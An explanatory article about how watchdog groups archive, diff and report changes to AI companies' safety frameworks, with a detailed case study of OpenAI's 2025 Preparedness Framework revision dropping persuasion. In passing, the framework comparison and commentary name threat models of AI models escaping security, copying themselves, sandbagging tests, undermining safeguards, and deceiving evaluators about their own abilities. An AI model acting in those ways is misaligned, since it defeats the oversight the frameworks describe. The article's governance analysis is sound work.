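# How watchdogs track changes to the risk domains in AI developers' safety frameworks

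## Safety frameworks, risk domains and the groups that track them

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents, generally known as safety frameworks, that set out which severe dangers they test for and what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The companies write these documents themselves and can change them when they like. A reader who has only the current version cannot tell whether an earlier one promised more. Since 2024 a few outside groups, some of them tiny, have kept the old versions, compared them with the new ones and published the differences.

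### The parts of a framework

A model that could help a beginner make a known biological weapon is a useful example of a danger to follow through a framework from start to finish.

Biological weapons are a *risk domain*, a kind of danger that the framework covers. The developer describes a threat model, which is a plausible route from the model to the harm. In this case, the model gives someone with some scientific training the guidance they would otherwise have lacked. The developer then sets a *capability threshold*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, reproduces each company's thresholds. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create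 known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means that only help beyond what a person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021 counts. A model reaches the next threshold, Critical, if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering job without a human.

Developers run *evaluations* to find out whether a model has reached the line. They can't ask volunteers to build the weapon, so they use stand-in tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much access to the model helps novices. It also tested how well the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. Developers usually publish such results in a system card, the report released with a model. OpenAI, for instance, reported that before it added mitigations, its research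 agent, deep research, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

Crossing a threshold triggers the *required safeguards*. Some protect the model's weights, the file of numbers a thief would need to run the model without the company's controls. Others limit what users can get out of the model. OpenAI's framework requires security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release for a model at High. For a model at Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. Some frameworks also provide for a halt if the safeguards are not ready. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks it compared, and conditions for halting development in eight.

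Companies can set different thresholds for similar risks, so a model could cross one company's threshold and stay under another's. Anthropic, in the version of its policy that METR used, set its threshold at significant help to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, and included radiological and nuclear weapons. Microsoft has four grades of risk. It rates meaningful help to a "medium-skilled actor" with a known weapon as High, and reserves Critical for models that significantly lower the barriers for a low-skilled actor or help an expert towards a highly dangerous novel threat. A company could also loosen its threshold without changing its list of domains. If OpenAI moved its baseline from the tools of 2021 to those of 2026, which include very capable chatbots, a new model would have to add much more help before it counted as High.

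### What a place on the list brings

OpenAI commits to maintaining a threat model and setting thresholds for every domain in its Tracked Categories. The tests described above check whether a model has reached a threshold, and the safeguards apply when it has. Risks outside these categories have no thresholds. OpenAI may still study them and publish its findings, but it has not promised to hold back a model because of them.

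In December 2025, Google DeepMind's framework covered harmful manipulation as a separate domain, while the Tracked Categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If both companies had trained an equally persuasive model that month, only Google DeepMind would have had a stated level in its framework to measure it against.

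The table lists the twelve frameworks METR compared and the domains it found in each. The dates come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study that collected the public versions of all twelve. "CBRN" refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "misalignment" to a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

| Developer | First version | Risk domains in METR's December 2025 comparison |
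|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | CBRN; autonomous AI research; cyber operations |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
| Naver | June 2024 | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons |
| Magic | July 2024 | Cyberoffence; AI research; autonomous replication; biological weapons |
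| Meta | February 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological |
| G42 | February 2025 | Biological; offensive cybersecurity |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | CBRN; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | February 2025 | CBRN; offensive cyber operations; automated AI research |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |
| Cohere | February 2025 | Malicious use, such as malware and child sexual exploitation; harmful outputs, such as illegal discrimination |
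| NVIDIA | February 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; persuasion and manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale |

Almost every framework in the table covers weapons and cyberattacks, and most cover some form of AI autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, describes the same core and notes that a minority of frameworks also cover discrimination and child sexual exploitation. Developers add risk domains as well as remove them, and the report records that several added sections in 2025 on manipulation, misalignment and models that copy themselves and acquire resources.

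Listing a risk domain commits a company to less in some frameworks than in others. METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. NVIDIA lists persuasion and discrimination, which most companies leave out, but sets no capability level that would require a fixed response. Counting domains is therefore a poor way to judge which companies are more careful. Comparing two versions of one company's list is more reliable, because the earlier version serves as the standard.

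### From one policy to twelve

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI published its own, labelled a beta, in December. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the AI Seoul Summit, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

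The commitments are voluntary. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories agree to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, assess whether their models have breached those thresholds, and explain how mitigations will keep risk below them. "In the extreme", they commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations cannot keep risk below the thresholds. They also promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

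The signatories note that their approaches may evolve, and promise that when this happens they will "provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". This commits them to explaining changes, but a company can explain why it has a new version without listing what it removed from the old one. Much of the trackers' work is finding these unlisted removals.

The deadline led more companies to publish frameworks. METR had three detailed frameworks to work with in its first comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Seven of the twelve in the table came out between 3 and 17 February 2025, on either side of the French summit. MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025) reported that the number had more than doubled over the year. Growth then stopped, with METR counting twelve companies in December 2025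 and Zhu still counting twelve in September 2026. Six of the original sixteen signatories are missing from METR's list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. The list includes Magic and NVIDIA, which were not among the sixteen.

The changes since early 2025 have been revisions to frameworks that already existed. By Zhu's count, seven of the twelve companies have published more than one labelled version. Anthropic has published nine, xAI five, Google DeepMind four, and OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver two each. California law now requires large developers to publish a framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to maintain one and send each update to the EU's AI Office. The wording of each version therefore matters more than it did in 2023.

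### The trackers

The simplest record of changes is an archive, METR's *Published company policies*, which keeps superseded versions of the documents beside current ones. A reader can open Anthropic's September 2023 policy next to version 3.4, for example. Zhu dates version 3.4 to 8 July 2026, so METR has updated the page since then. The collection includes all nine Anthropic versions in Zhu's corpus. METR doesn't comment there on what changed, so readers have to compare the versions themselves. It also warns that indexing a document is not an endorsement of it. The warning is relevant because METR introduced the concept of these policies, writes sample frameworks and offers to help companies that are considering one.

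The Midas Project is an American nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' policies. Tyler Johnston founded it in early 2024 and is its executive director. It relies on public donations, and most participants in its campaigns are unpaid volunteers. Its main tracking tool is a website called Watchtower. Zhu, who consulted the site in September 2026, describes it as a log of edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones.

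Watchtower covers violations of safety policies as well as changes to them, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a 2026 article in The Midas Project's newsletter. One of her cases involves no change to a policy. On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", so The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added later that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the release, Google brought out Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep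 Think had been running on the new model all along, though unlike the dates and scores, this is not a matter of record.

The same care applies to The Midas Project as a whole, because it campaigns as well as keeping records. It organised an open letter to OpenAI with more than 10,000 signatures and compiled a dossier on the company's governance. Zhu criticises Watchtower's method, saying that it documents unannounced edits but defines no measure of them and reports no check on its own reliability. An entry can still be correct despite these concerns, and anyone with both versions of a document can check an entry about an edit. METR's archive often supplies both versions.

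The Midas Project runs a second site, the Seoul Tracker. As the deadline passed in February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) announced a report on how far the sixteen companies had kept their promises. The tracker rates the companies on five components, so it measures what they had done by the deadline more than it records changes over time.

AI Lab Watch was the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) launched it on 30 April 2024 as "unincorporated, unfunded, not affiliated with any orgs/people". The site's main feature was a scorecard that rated companies on the safety actions Stein-Perlman thought they should take. A separate page, unconnected to the scores, recorded companies' commitments, and the site's blog compared frameworks when they changed. For example, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* compared OpenAI's new version with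 the old and called the new one "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate".

Stein-Perlman later rebuilt the scorecard from scratch. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he did not feel great about the numbers and "mostly" saw the site as a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 37% was supposed to mean, but Stein-Perlman maintained that the numbers were much better than nothing. The project appears to be over, since he now lists the site under "Previously" in his forum profile and gives his current work as researching donation opportunities. AI Lab Watch remains useful for the revisions of 2024 and 2025, but it is unlikely to cover new ones.

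The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic came first with a C+. Axios notes that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates who share the institute's worries about advanced AI. Mistral, which failed, objected that the approach penalises companies that release their models' weights. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks themselves against 65 criteria.

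Disputes like Mistral's are about what counts as good practice. They don't arise when the claim is only that a sentence in one version is missing from the next, although people can still argue over whether the sentence mattered. Grades also become outdated when a developer revises its framework. Zhu advises anyone who scores a framework to name the version and score it again after a revision. For example, a grade for the version of Anthropic's policy in force in January 2026 was five versions out of date by July.

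## How a tracker detects a change and brings it to the press

Watchdogs were comparing versions of company documents long before AI companies had safety frameworks. In 2009 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, was running TOSBack, a site that tracked changes to 44 website policies. Willison's *TOSBack* describes how the site highlighted changes with a diff engine. A *diff* compares two versions of a text and marks what someone added, removed or reworded. ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* reports that researchers who collect privacy policies have long worked in the same way. The project it describes applies the method to Australian government agencies' statements about their use of AI.

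A tracker saves dated copies of a safety framework, runs a diff, compares the result with the company's own list of changes and judges which changes matter. It then asks the company about the change, publishes the finding and alerts reporters. Software can save the copies and run the diff, but most of the other steps need a person.

### Saving and comparing copies

A tracker needs its own dated copies because the date on a page can be wrong. For example, one archived copy of Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page where the company reports on its voluntary commitments, is dated 19 November 2024 (Anthropic, 2024). But its text includes the announcement of the Anthropic Economic Index, a study of how people use AI in their work, and the current version of the hub lists that launch under February 2025. Someone at the company must have edited the page without changing the date, so a tracker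 that checked only the date would have missed the edit.

Automated trackers visit a page on a schedule and compute a hash, a short code derived from the text. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so a new hash shows that the page has changed, but not how. A diff, which compares the old and new versions, shows which words were added or removed.

A diff between that archived copy and the current hub, which Anthropic last updated on 23 July 2026, shows dozens of edits. Claude, Anthropic's model, was available in over 160 countries and is now available in over 170. The UK AI Safety Institute has become the UK AI Security Institute, because the British government renamed it. In the archived copy, Anthropic also said that it did not, by default, train its models on what users typed, including users of the free version. Anthropic has removed that sentence and now tells customers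 that they can opt out of training in their account settings. Software marks all three edits the same way, so a person has to notice that the last one replaces a default protection with a setting that users must change themselves.

The tracker next compares the diff with the *changelog*, the developer's own list of what changed between versions. A change that appears in the diff but in neither the changelog nor the announcement is an unlisted change. Some documents have no changelog. Anthropic's hub has a date and links to archived copies for each half-year since January 2025, but no list of edits. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency keeps a central register of the statements that the Canberra project follows, but ANU Cybernetics found that it publishes no version history. If a company removes a sentence and restores it between two official copies, only an outsider's copy will show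 the removal.

### Classifying a change

Once a tracker finds a change, it can work out what kind of change it is and how openly the company made it. The table below lists the main types, with made-up examples about biological weapons.

| Type of change | What happens in the framework | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain added | The company lists a danger that the earlier version left out | Biological weapons join a list that covered only cyberattacks |
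| Domain dropped | The danger disappears from the framework | The new version has nothing about biological weapons |
| Domain demoted | The company still studies or watches the danger, without binding thresholds | The company researches biological risks, but no test result obliges it to act |
| Domains merged | Two or more entries become one | Biological and nuclear weapons become a single entry on weapons |
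| Threshold moved | The level of ability that calls for a response rises or falls | Safeguards once applied when a model could help novices, and now apply only when it could help experts |
| Scope narrowed | A rule covers fewer models, people or situations | Tests cover public releases but no longer cover models that only staff use |

Demotions are easy to miss because a search for "biological" finds the word in both versions, and only a close reading shows that no decision now depends on the test results. Mergers need the same care, since a combined entry may keep both old thresholds or lose one. When a threshold moves, a tracker has to say whether the change makes the framework stricter or looser.

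How openly the company made the change is a separate matter, with four levels.

| Disclosure | What the company tells readers |
|---|---|
| Explained | It names the change and gives a reason |
| Listed but not explained | It names the change in its announcement or changelog and gives no reason |
| Unlisted | It announces a new version but leaves this change out of the announcement and changelog |
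| No notice | It edits the text without announcing a new version |

One revision can contain changes with different levels of disclosure. A company might explain at length why it added a domain but leave a loosened threshold off its list of changes. The level of disclosure doesn't show how important a change is, since a company can openly explain a drastic cut or correct a spelling mistake without notice. Edits made without notice are the hardest to catch, because outsiders have no announced version to prompt a comparison with the old one, and only someone who was already saving copies will find the change.

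### From a finding to a news story

A tracker can ask the company about a finding before publishing it, as The Midas Project did with Google over Deep Think. The company may have moved the text to another page, or may have a reason that it never wrote down. But asking first also gives the company a chance to restore the text before anyone else sees that it was missing.

The Midas Project publishes on Watchtower and on social media, and also writes directly for the press. In February 2025 it sent a release about its Seoul report through the distribution service EIN Presswire, and the website *Journal of Cyber Policy* reposted it. Press coverage is part of the group's plan for changing what companies do. The group says on its website that when it finds a company backtracking, it documents the gap and will "publicly press for corrective action". It tries to mobilise employees, customers and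 allied groups until the company adopts the safeguards the group wants.

A reporter on a deadline who has dated copies of both versions can check in a few minutes whether a sentence was removed. Checking whether the removal matters takes longer, and a story can easily claim more about its importance than the evidence supports.

### Anthropic's transparency hub, March 2025

A case from March 2025 shows most of these steps, although it concerns a web page and not a safety framework.

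In July 2023 the Biden administration announced promises by leading AI companies, and AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) preserves a copy. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta were among those that agreed to test their systems before release, invest in cybersecurity and develop ways of watermarking AI-generated content. Anthropic later set up its hub to report on these and other promises. When it opened, the hub covered 72 promises from the previous 16 months, according to MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*. The White House commitments are fourth in a list of eight at the bottom of the archived copy of the hub page that carries the November 2024 date.

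In early March 2025 The Midas Project found that Anthropic had removed the commitments, and said so in a series of posts on X. The technology news site TechCrunch reported the removal on 5 March. Hours later Anthropic stated that it still held to the commitments. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in The Midas Project's thread that "This isn't a change in substance and has caused some confusion", and added that the company was working on a fix.

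The story spread to other outlets the next day. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that the deleted promises included sharing information about AI risks across the industry and researching bias and discrimination. Separate promises about AI-generated sexual images were still on the page. The article also described President Trump's repeal of a Biden order on AI and the removal of language about diversity from several technology companies' websites since his election. It gives no evidence that Anthropic made the edit for political reasons, though a reader could easily conclude that it did.

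The headline also overstated the finding. Anthropic had removed the promises from a list, which is different from withdrawing them, and the company said within hours that it had not withdrawn them. People of Color in Tech also overstated the evidence in Anthropic's favour. It reported that Clark had said the removal was unintentional, but in the words it quoted, he said only that the substance had not changed.

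On the disclosure scale, this was a change with no notice. None of the types in the first table fits it properly, because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still had the same risk domains and thresholds. The nearest match is a dropped domain, but promises on a web page shouldn't count as entries in a framework. The hub only describes how the company is meeting promises it made elsewhere.

An item on the list also doesn't prove that a company is keeping the promise. A year after the White House announcement, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* found that the companies had kept their promises unevenly. Deleting the item therefore changed what Anthropic told the public about its promises, but didn't show how well it was keeping them.

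The commitments were again item four of eight when Anthropic (2025) updated the hub on 28 August 2025. This fits Clark's account of a confusing edit that the company meant to fix. It would also fit a deliberate removal that Anthropic reversed after bad publicity, and a diff can't show which happened. Both the August copy and the one dated November 2024 include the item, so anyone who relied on them alone would not know that the commitments had been missing.

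Anthropic still introduces the hub as an account of how it is "meeting and working towards our voluntary commitments", and still lists them there. Under most topics it names the related commitments, such as the Seoul commitments and a G7 code of conduct, but it doesn't name the 2023 White House commitments under any topic. This doesn't show that Anthropic has removed them again, because the two older copies of the page didn't name them under any topic either, only in the list at the end.

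The hub matters even though it is only a web page. In April 2025, about six weeks after the episode, Anthropic submitted its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which describes its safety practices under a G7 scheme. The report answers a question about how the company defines and classifies risks by referring to the hub's "Risk Identification" section. Anthropic can therefore change its answer by editing that section, without changing the report.

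### False alarms and missed changes

The Midas Project was right that text had disappeared from the hub. Automated trackers can be wrong even about whether text has disappeared, or can report a change unrelated to the document.

ConductAtlas is a commercial service that tracks the policies of 59 AI platforms, including their safety frameworks, according to its *AI governance observatory*. On 11 August 2026, it logged a change to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which is separate from the Preparedness Framework. ConductAtlas (2026) rated the change low in severity and wrote in its summary that the framework "now leads with this cybersecurity-focused governance piece".

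The diff beneath that summary shows no change to the framework. The service had compared copies from 21 July and 11 August, each eight sentences long, and found one modified "sentence", which was a row of links under the words "Keep reading". OpenAI had published an article, "Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows", on 10 August, and its link took first place in the row and pushed out the oldest of the three links already there.

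Anyone who read the before and after text would have quickly dismissed the alert. The summary is more misleading than the diff, because it presents a link to an article as part of the framework. A reporter who saw only the summary might think that OpenAI had given cybersecurity a new priority. The copies are also only eight sentences long, which is very short for a framework, so the service may have been watching a page that introduces the document. If the full text is in a separate file, OpenAI could rewrite it without setting off an alert.

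Trackers can reduce false alarms by choosing which part of a page their software compares. Bayton's *Introducing DeltaWatch* (2026) describes a monitoring tool that can remove menus, headers, footers and sidebars before it runs a diff. Users can also limit the comparison to a single paragraph. Narrowing the comparison would probably have prevented the OpenAI alert. But the setting that removes menus and sidebars also removes text that a page hides from view. Some pages hide their lists until a reader clicks on them, so a tracker using that setting could miss a deletion from such a list.

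Open Terms Archive, a public project that keeps a collection of generative AI companies' policies, is a useful comparison. Its software has checked documents twice a day since 11 November 2025, and the collection now covers 56 documents from 12 services, which makes 112 checks a day. If a stray link triggered a false alarm in one check out of a hundred, someone would have to deal with about one a day. The project leaves interpretation to people by asking contributors to write memos about changes. It also asks for help to restore "failing terms", documents that its software can no longer collect properly. These are a bigger problem than false alarms, which a person can discard, because a version that the software fails to save may be lost for good if nobody else has a copy.

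Tracking can also stop, as it did on 1 December 2025 for Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib*, an earlier collection of 141 documents from 48 services. A law clinic at Sciences Po, a French university, started the collection in September 2023 to study how AI services were responding to draft laws, and volunteers took it over when the research finished. The newer collection is limited to 12 services, so at least 36 of the original 48 are not in it. Researchers who want to know how those companies changed their terms in 2026 will need to find copies elsewhere.

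### The argument over a "wall of shame"

Even an accurate record of broken promises may have bad effects. Some trackers collect such promises to embarrass companies. The campaign group ControlAI keeps a list, *Artificial Guarantees*, of inconsistent statements and broken promises by AI companies and their leaders.

Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, has objected that a "wall of shame" discourages companies from making promises that outsiders can check. A company that makes no promises would never appear on it. He thinks a company that keeps only some of its serious promises is usually better than one that makes none.

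Comparing versions of frameworks has the same bias. Trackers have many chances to find weakened wording across Anthropic's nine versions, but they can't detect NVIDIA loosening a threshold it never set. The method doesn't cover Samsung and IBM at all, because they are missing from METR's list and a comparison requires two versions.

One reader suggested to Stein-Perlman that a table could solve the problem. Each row would be an action that companies should take. A company's cell would be black if it had never promised the action, orange if it had promised and green if it had done it, so making a promise would always make a company look better. Stein-Perlman agreed that this would be progress, but replied that nearly all commitments are too weak or vague to be worth much, and that statements about the future are easy to make. A company with a vague policy can comply with it and still be unsafe.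 He therefore thinks people put too much weight on compliance and too little on whether a company is on course to be safe.

On AI Lab Watch, he argued that a company that identifies a good action should announce it and, where relevant, show that it is taking it. He said an announcement draws attention to the action and makes the company more likely to follow through. He worries that companies will announce less if critics can later use every announcement against them.

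The case for publicity is that, if nobody checks, companies can earn goodwill from safety promises with almost no effort. In its February 2025 release, The Midas Project quoted Jimmy Pham, who said that governments and civil society must stop companies from profiting from the reputation that safety promises bring while failing to keep them. Checking makes empty promises riskier for companies, but it also makes sincere ones riskier, which is Stein-Perlman's point. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the industry's bigger problem is too few promises or too many empty ones. California's law has since weakened his objection a little, because large developers there can no longer avoid scrutiny by publishing nothing, although they can still keep the wording vague.

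There is little evidence on whether publicity works. Anthropic put the White House commitments back on its hub, but that only required restoring one line on a web page. Keeping a promise that delays a profitable model is much harder. In July 2026 Axios reported the Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments even as their models grew more powerful. The Midas Project had been running for more than two years by then and hadn't stopped companies from weakening their promises, though they might have weakened them further if nobody had been watching.

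A tracker can partly answer Stein-Perlman's objection by recording new domains and well-explained changes as carefully as cuts. A company that publishes a detailed framework would then get some credit for the detail, as well as criticism if it later removes some of it.

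## OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. OpenAI announced this change, but comparing the two versions reveals several others that appear in neither its announcement nor its changelog. Most of them loosened the framework, but at least one made it stricter.

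### The two versions side by side

OpenAI published the beta version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 18 December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023) and replaced it with Version 2 in April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). The table shows where each part of the beta's list of tracked risks went.

| Part of the framework | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Tracked | Kept, with reworded thresholds |
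| CBRN weapons | Tracked as one domain | Biological and chemical weapons tracked; nuclear and radiological weapons in a Research Category | Narrowed, and partly demoted |
| Model autonomy | Tracked | AI self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and autonomous replication in Research Categories | Split, and partly demoted |
| Persuasion | Tracked | On neither list | Dropped |
| "Unknown unknowns" | A continuous search for new kinds of catastrophic risk | No such process | Dropped |
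| Sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests) and undermining safeguards | Not listed | Research Categories | Added |
| Risk levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical | Cut from four to two |

Cybersecurity remained a tracked risk, but its top threshold changed. In the 2023 version, a model reached Critical if it could, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". In Version 2, it has to do this "in many hardened real-world critical systems". Taken literally, the new threshold is easier to reach, because breaking many well-defended systems takes less ability than breaking everything, and this makes the framework stricter. Zvi Mowshowitz nevertheless called the cyber thresholds "reworded but essentially unchanged" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a long reply in his AI newsletter. The edit became important in 2026.

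The biological and chemical thresholds moved the other way. In 2023 a model was Critical if it let anyone, trained or not, make a known weapon. OpenAI deleted that condition. The same model would now count as High, so OpenAI would need safeguards against misuse before releasing it but wouldn't have to stop developing it. OpenAI also used to rate a model High if it enabled an expert to develop any novel threat. Now only highly dangerous novel threats count, and a model that enables an expert to develop one is rated Critical. The new definitions are tidier, but each level has lost one of the ways a model could reach it. Mowshowitz, however, described the thresholds as strengthened and said the definitions made more sense.

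OpenAI said it demoted nuclear and radiological weapons because the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, so it can't fully study the risk on its own. A builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. Mowshowitz objects to much of Version 2 but not to this change, since he considers biological weapons by far the biggest of the four threats.

Mowshowitz was much less happy about the change to autonomy. Under the 2023 text, a model was Critical if it could survive and copy itself in the wild, escape past current security, or do AI research entirely on its own. OpenAI now puts self-copying in a Research Category because it says its threat models are not yet mature enough. Mowshowitz replied that a new benchmark, RepliBench, had just shown models getting close to this ability.

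A model can reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement by meeting either of two tests. The first is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The second is a generational improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Mowshowitz calculated that if each generation takes four weeks, at least three generations will pass before OpenAI can confirm that a model has met the second test. He was told that the second test is only a backstop for the first.

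In 2023 OpenAI also admitted that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It gave its Preparedness team the job of looking for unknown unknowns, meaning catastrophic risks that nobody had identified yet, and of making the case for adding them. In Version 2, OpenAI says only that it will review the Tracked Categories periodically, or when it learns something significant. Mowshowitz objects that the old process treated unidentified dangers as a threat in themselves, while the new one starts only once somebody has identified them. Stein-Perlman, on AI Lab Watch, welcomed the removal of the old process, writing that it "never made sense and OpenAI ignored it".

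The cut to two levels changed how OpenAI decides whether to release a model. Under the beta, it scored each model before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was High or lower. Under Version 2, it asks whether the model's abilities are High or Critical, and then whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI explained that Low and Medium played no operational part. Without them, a reader can learn that a model is below High but not how far below. Mowshowitz accepted that the two levels triggered nothing, but missed them as a common scale for outsiders to use when arguing about a model.

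### The ratings that ended

OpenAI used "persuasion" to mean a model's ability to convince people to change their beliefs or act on them. OpenAI was concerned in 2023 that a model can produce anything up to its own level of persuasiveness at almost no cost, whereas strong persuasion is rare among people because it takes them a lot of work. A model rated Medium was about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper. A model rated High matched "a country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A model rated Critical could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

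OpenAI published its persuasion ratings in system cards. In August 2024, it placed GPT-4o at the bottom edge of Medium, and it later rated o1, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 Medium. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities before he left the company, writes in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that his team built tests of whether ChatGPT could persuade users to vote a certain way.

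OpenAI has stopped publishing these ratings. Version 2 commits OpenAI to publishing test results for each Tracked Category, and persuasion is no longer one. Under the old framework, OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated Medium or lower, so a model rated one level higher on persuasion would have had to wait until safeguards lowered its score. OpenAI can still run the same tests, but the framework no longer requires it to act on the results.

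In 2023 OpenAI counted tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) as part of persuasion. Version 2 still mentions both topics in its Research Categories, with social engineering under long-range autonomy and deception under undermining safeguards. OpenAI completely removed the part about changing the views of large numbers of people.

### OpenAI's case for leaving persuasion out

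OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which it says Meta's framework partly informed:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the model to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
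- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can put it right.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It pointed to its definition of severe harm but didn't go through the criteria one by one, and doing so makes it less clear that persuasion fails to meet them.

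Whether persuasion counts as a severe risk depends on how severe harm is defined. A manipulated election might kill nobody and do damage that no one could agree how to price, so it falls outside a definition based on deaths and financial losses. Critical persuasion, as OpenAI described it in 2023, is harder to exclude. OpenAI had called a model with that capability a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states, and such a weapon could plausibly kill thousands of people. OpenAI had also included persuasion in what it called the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It didn't explain in 2025 why it had changed its mind.

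Persuasion probably meets the "net new" criterion. Although propaganda is old, the criterion covers scale and cost, which were OpenAI's concerns about persuasion in 2023.

A better argument for removal is that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, a story for Fortune, quoted an anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI who defended the change on these grounds. He added that persuasion is a more amorphous danger than helping someone with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. OpenAI had been publishing persuasion ratings for eight months, so it could evidently measure something, but it is unclear how well tests on volunteers predict effects on an election.

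Mowshowitz thought that the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion was the only technical ground for excluding persuasion. The criterion made sense to him because a company has less need to prepare for a harm that society can deal with after it starts. But people who have been persuaded may not want to undo the harm. A model at the old Critical level could presumably also persuade people that it was nowhere near that level.

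His argument is strong for that imaginary model but much weaker for GPT-4.5, which was about as persuasive as an ordinary op-ed. Still, a threshold is meant to be in place before a model reaches it. OpenAI kept a Critical threshold for cyberattacks when it had no model near that level, and it could have done the same for persuasion. Later in 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework.

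OpenAI also argued that it handles persuasion elsewhere. Its Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave, prohibits using them to manipulate political views. The company restricts the use of its products for campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates influence operations. It said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are. It also argued that many of the problems need a response from society as a whole, and cited its work with C2PA, a coalition that sets a technical standard for showing where media came from.

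Most of these measures deal with what users do after OpenAI releases a model. None sets a level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI would hold a model back. Labeling a video's origin also does little to limit persuasion in a long private conversation in which the user already knows they are talking to a machine.

Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or fold it into its existing rules for models and users. OpenAI's text supports both readings. Krishna added that it wasn't yet clear how this would work in areas like politics, where the persuasive abilities of AI are "still a contested issue". He mostly described the change and didn't say that OpenAI was wrong, though the story introduces him among the critics.

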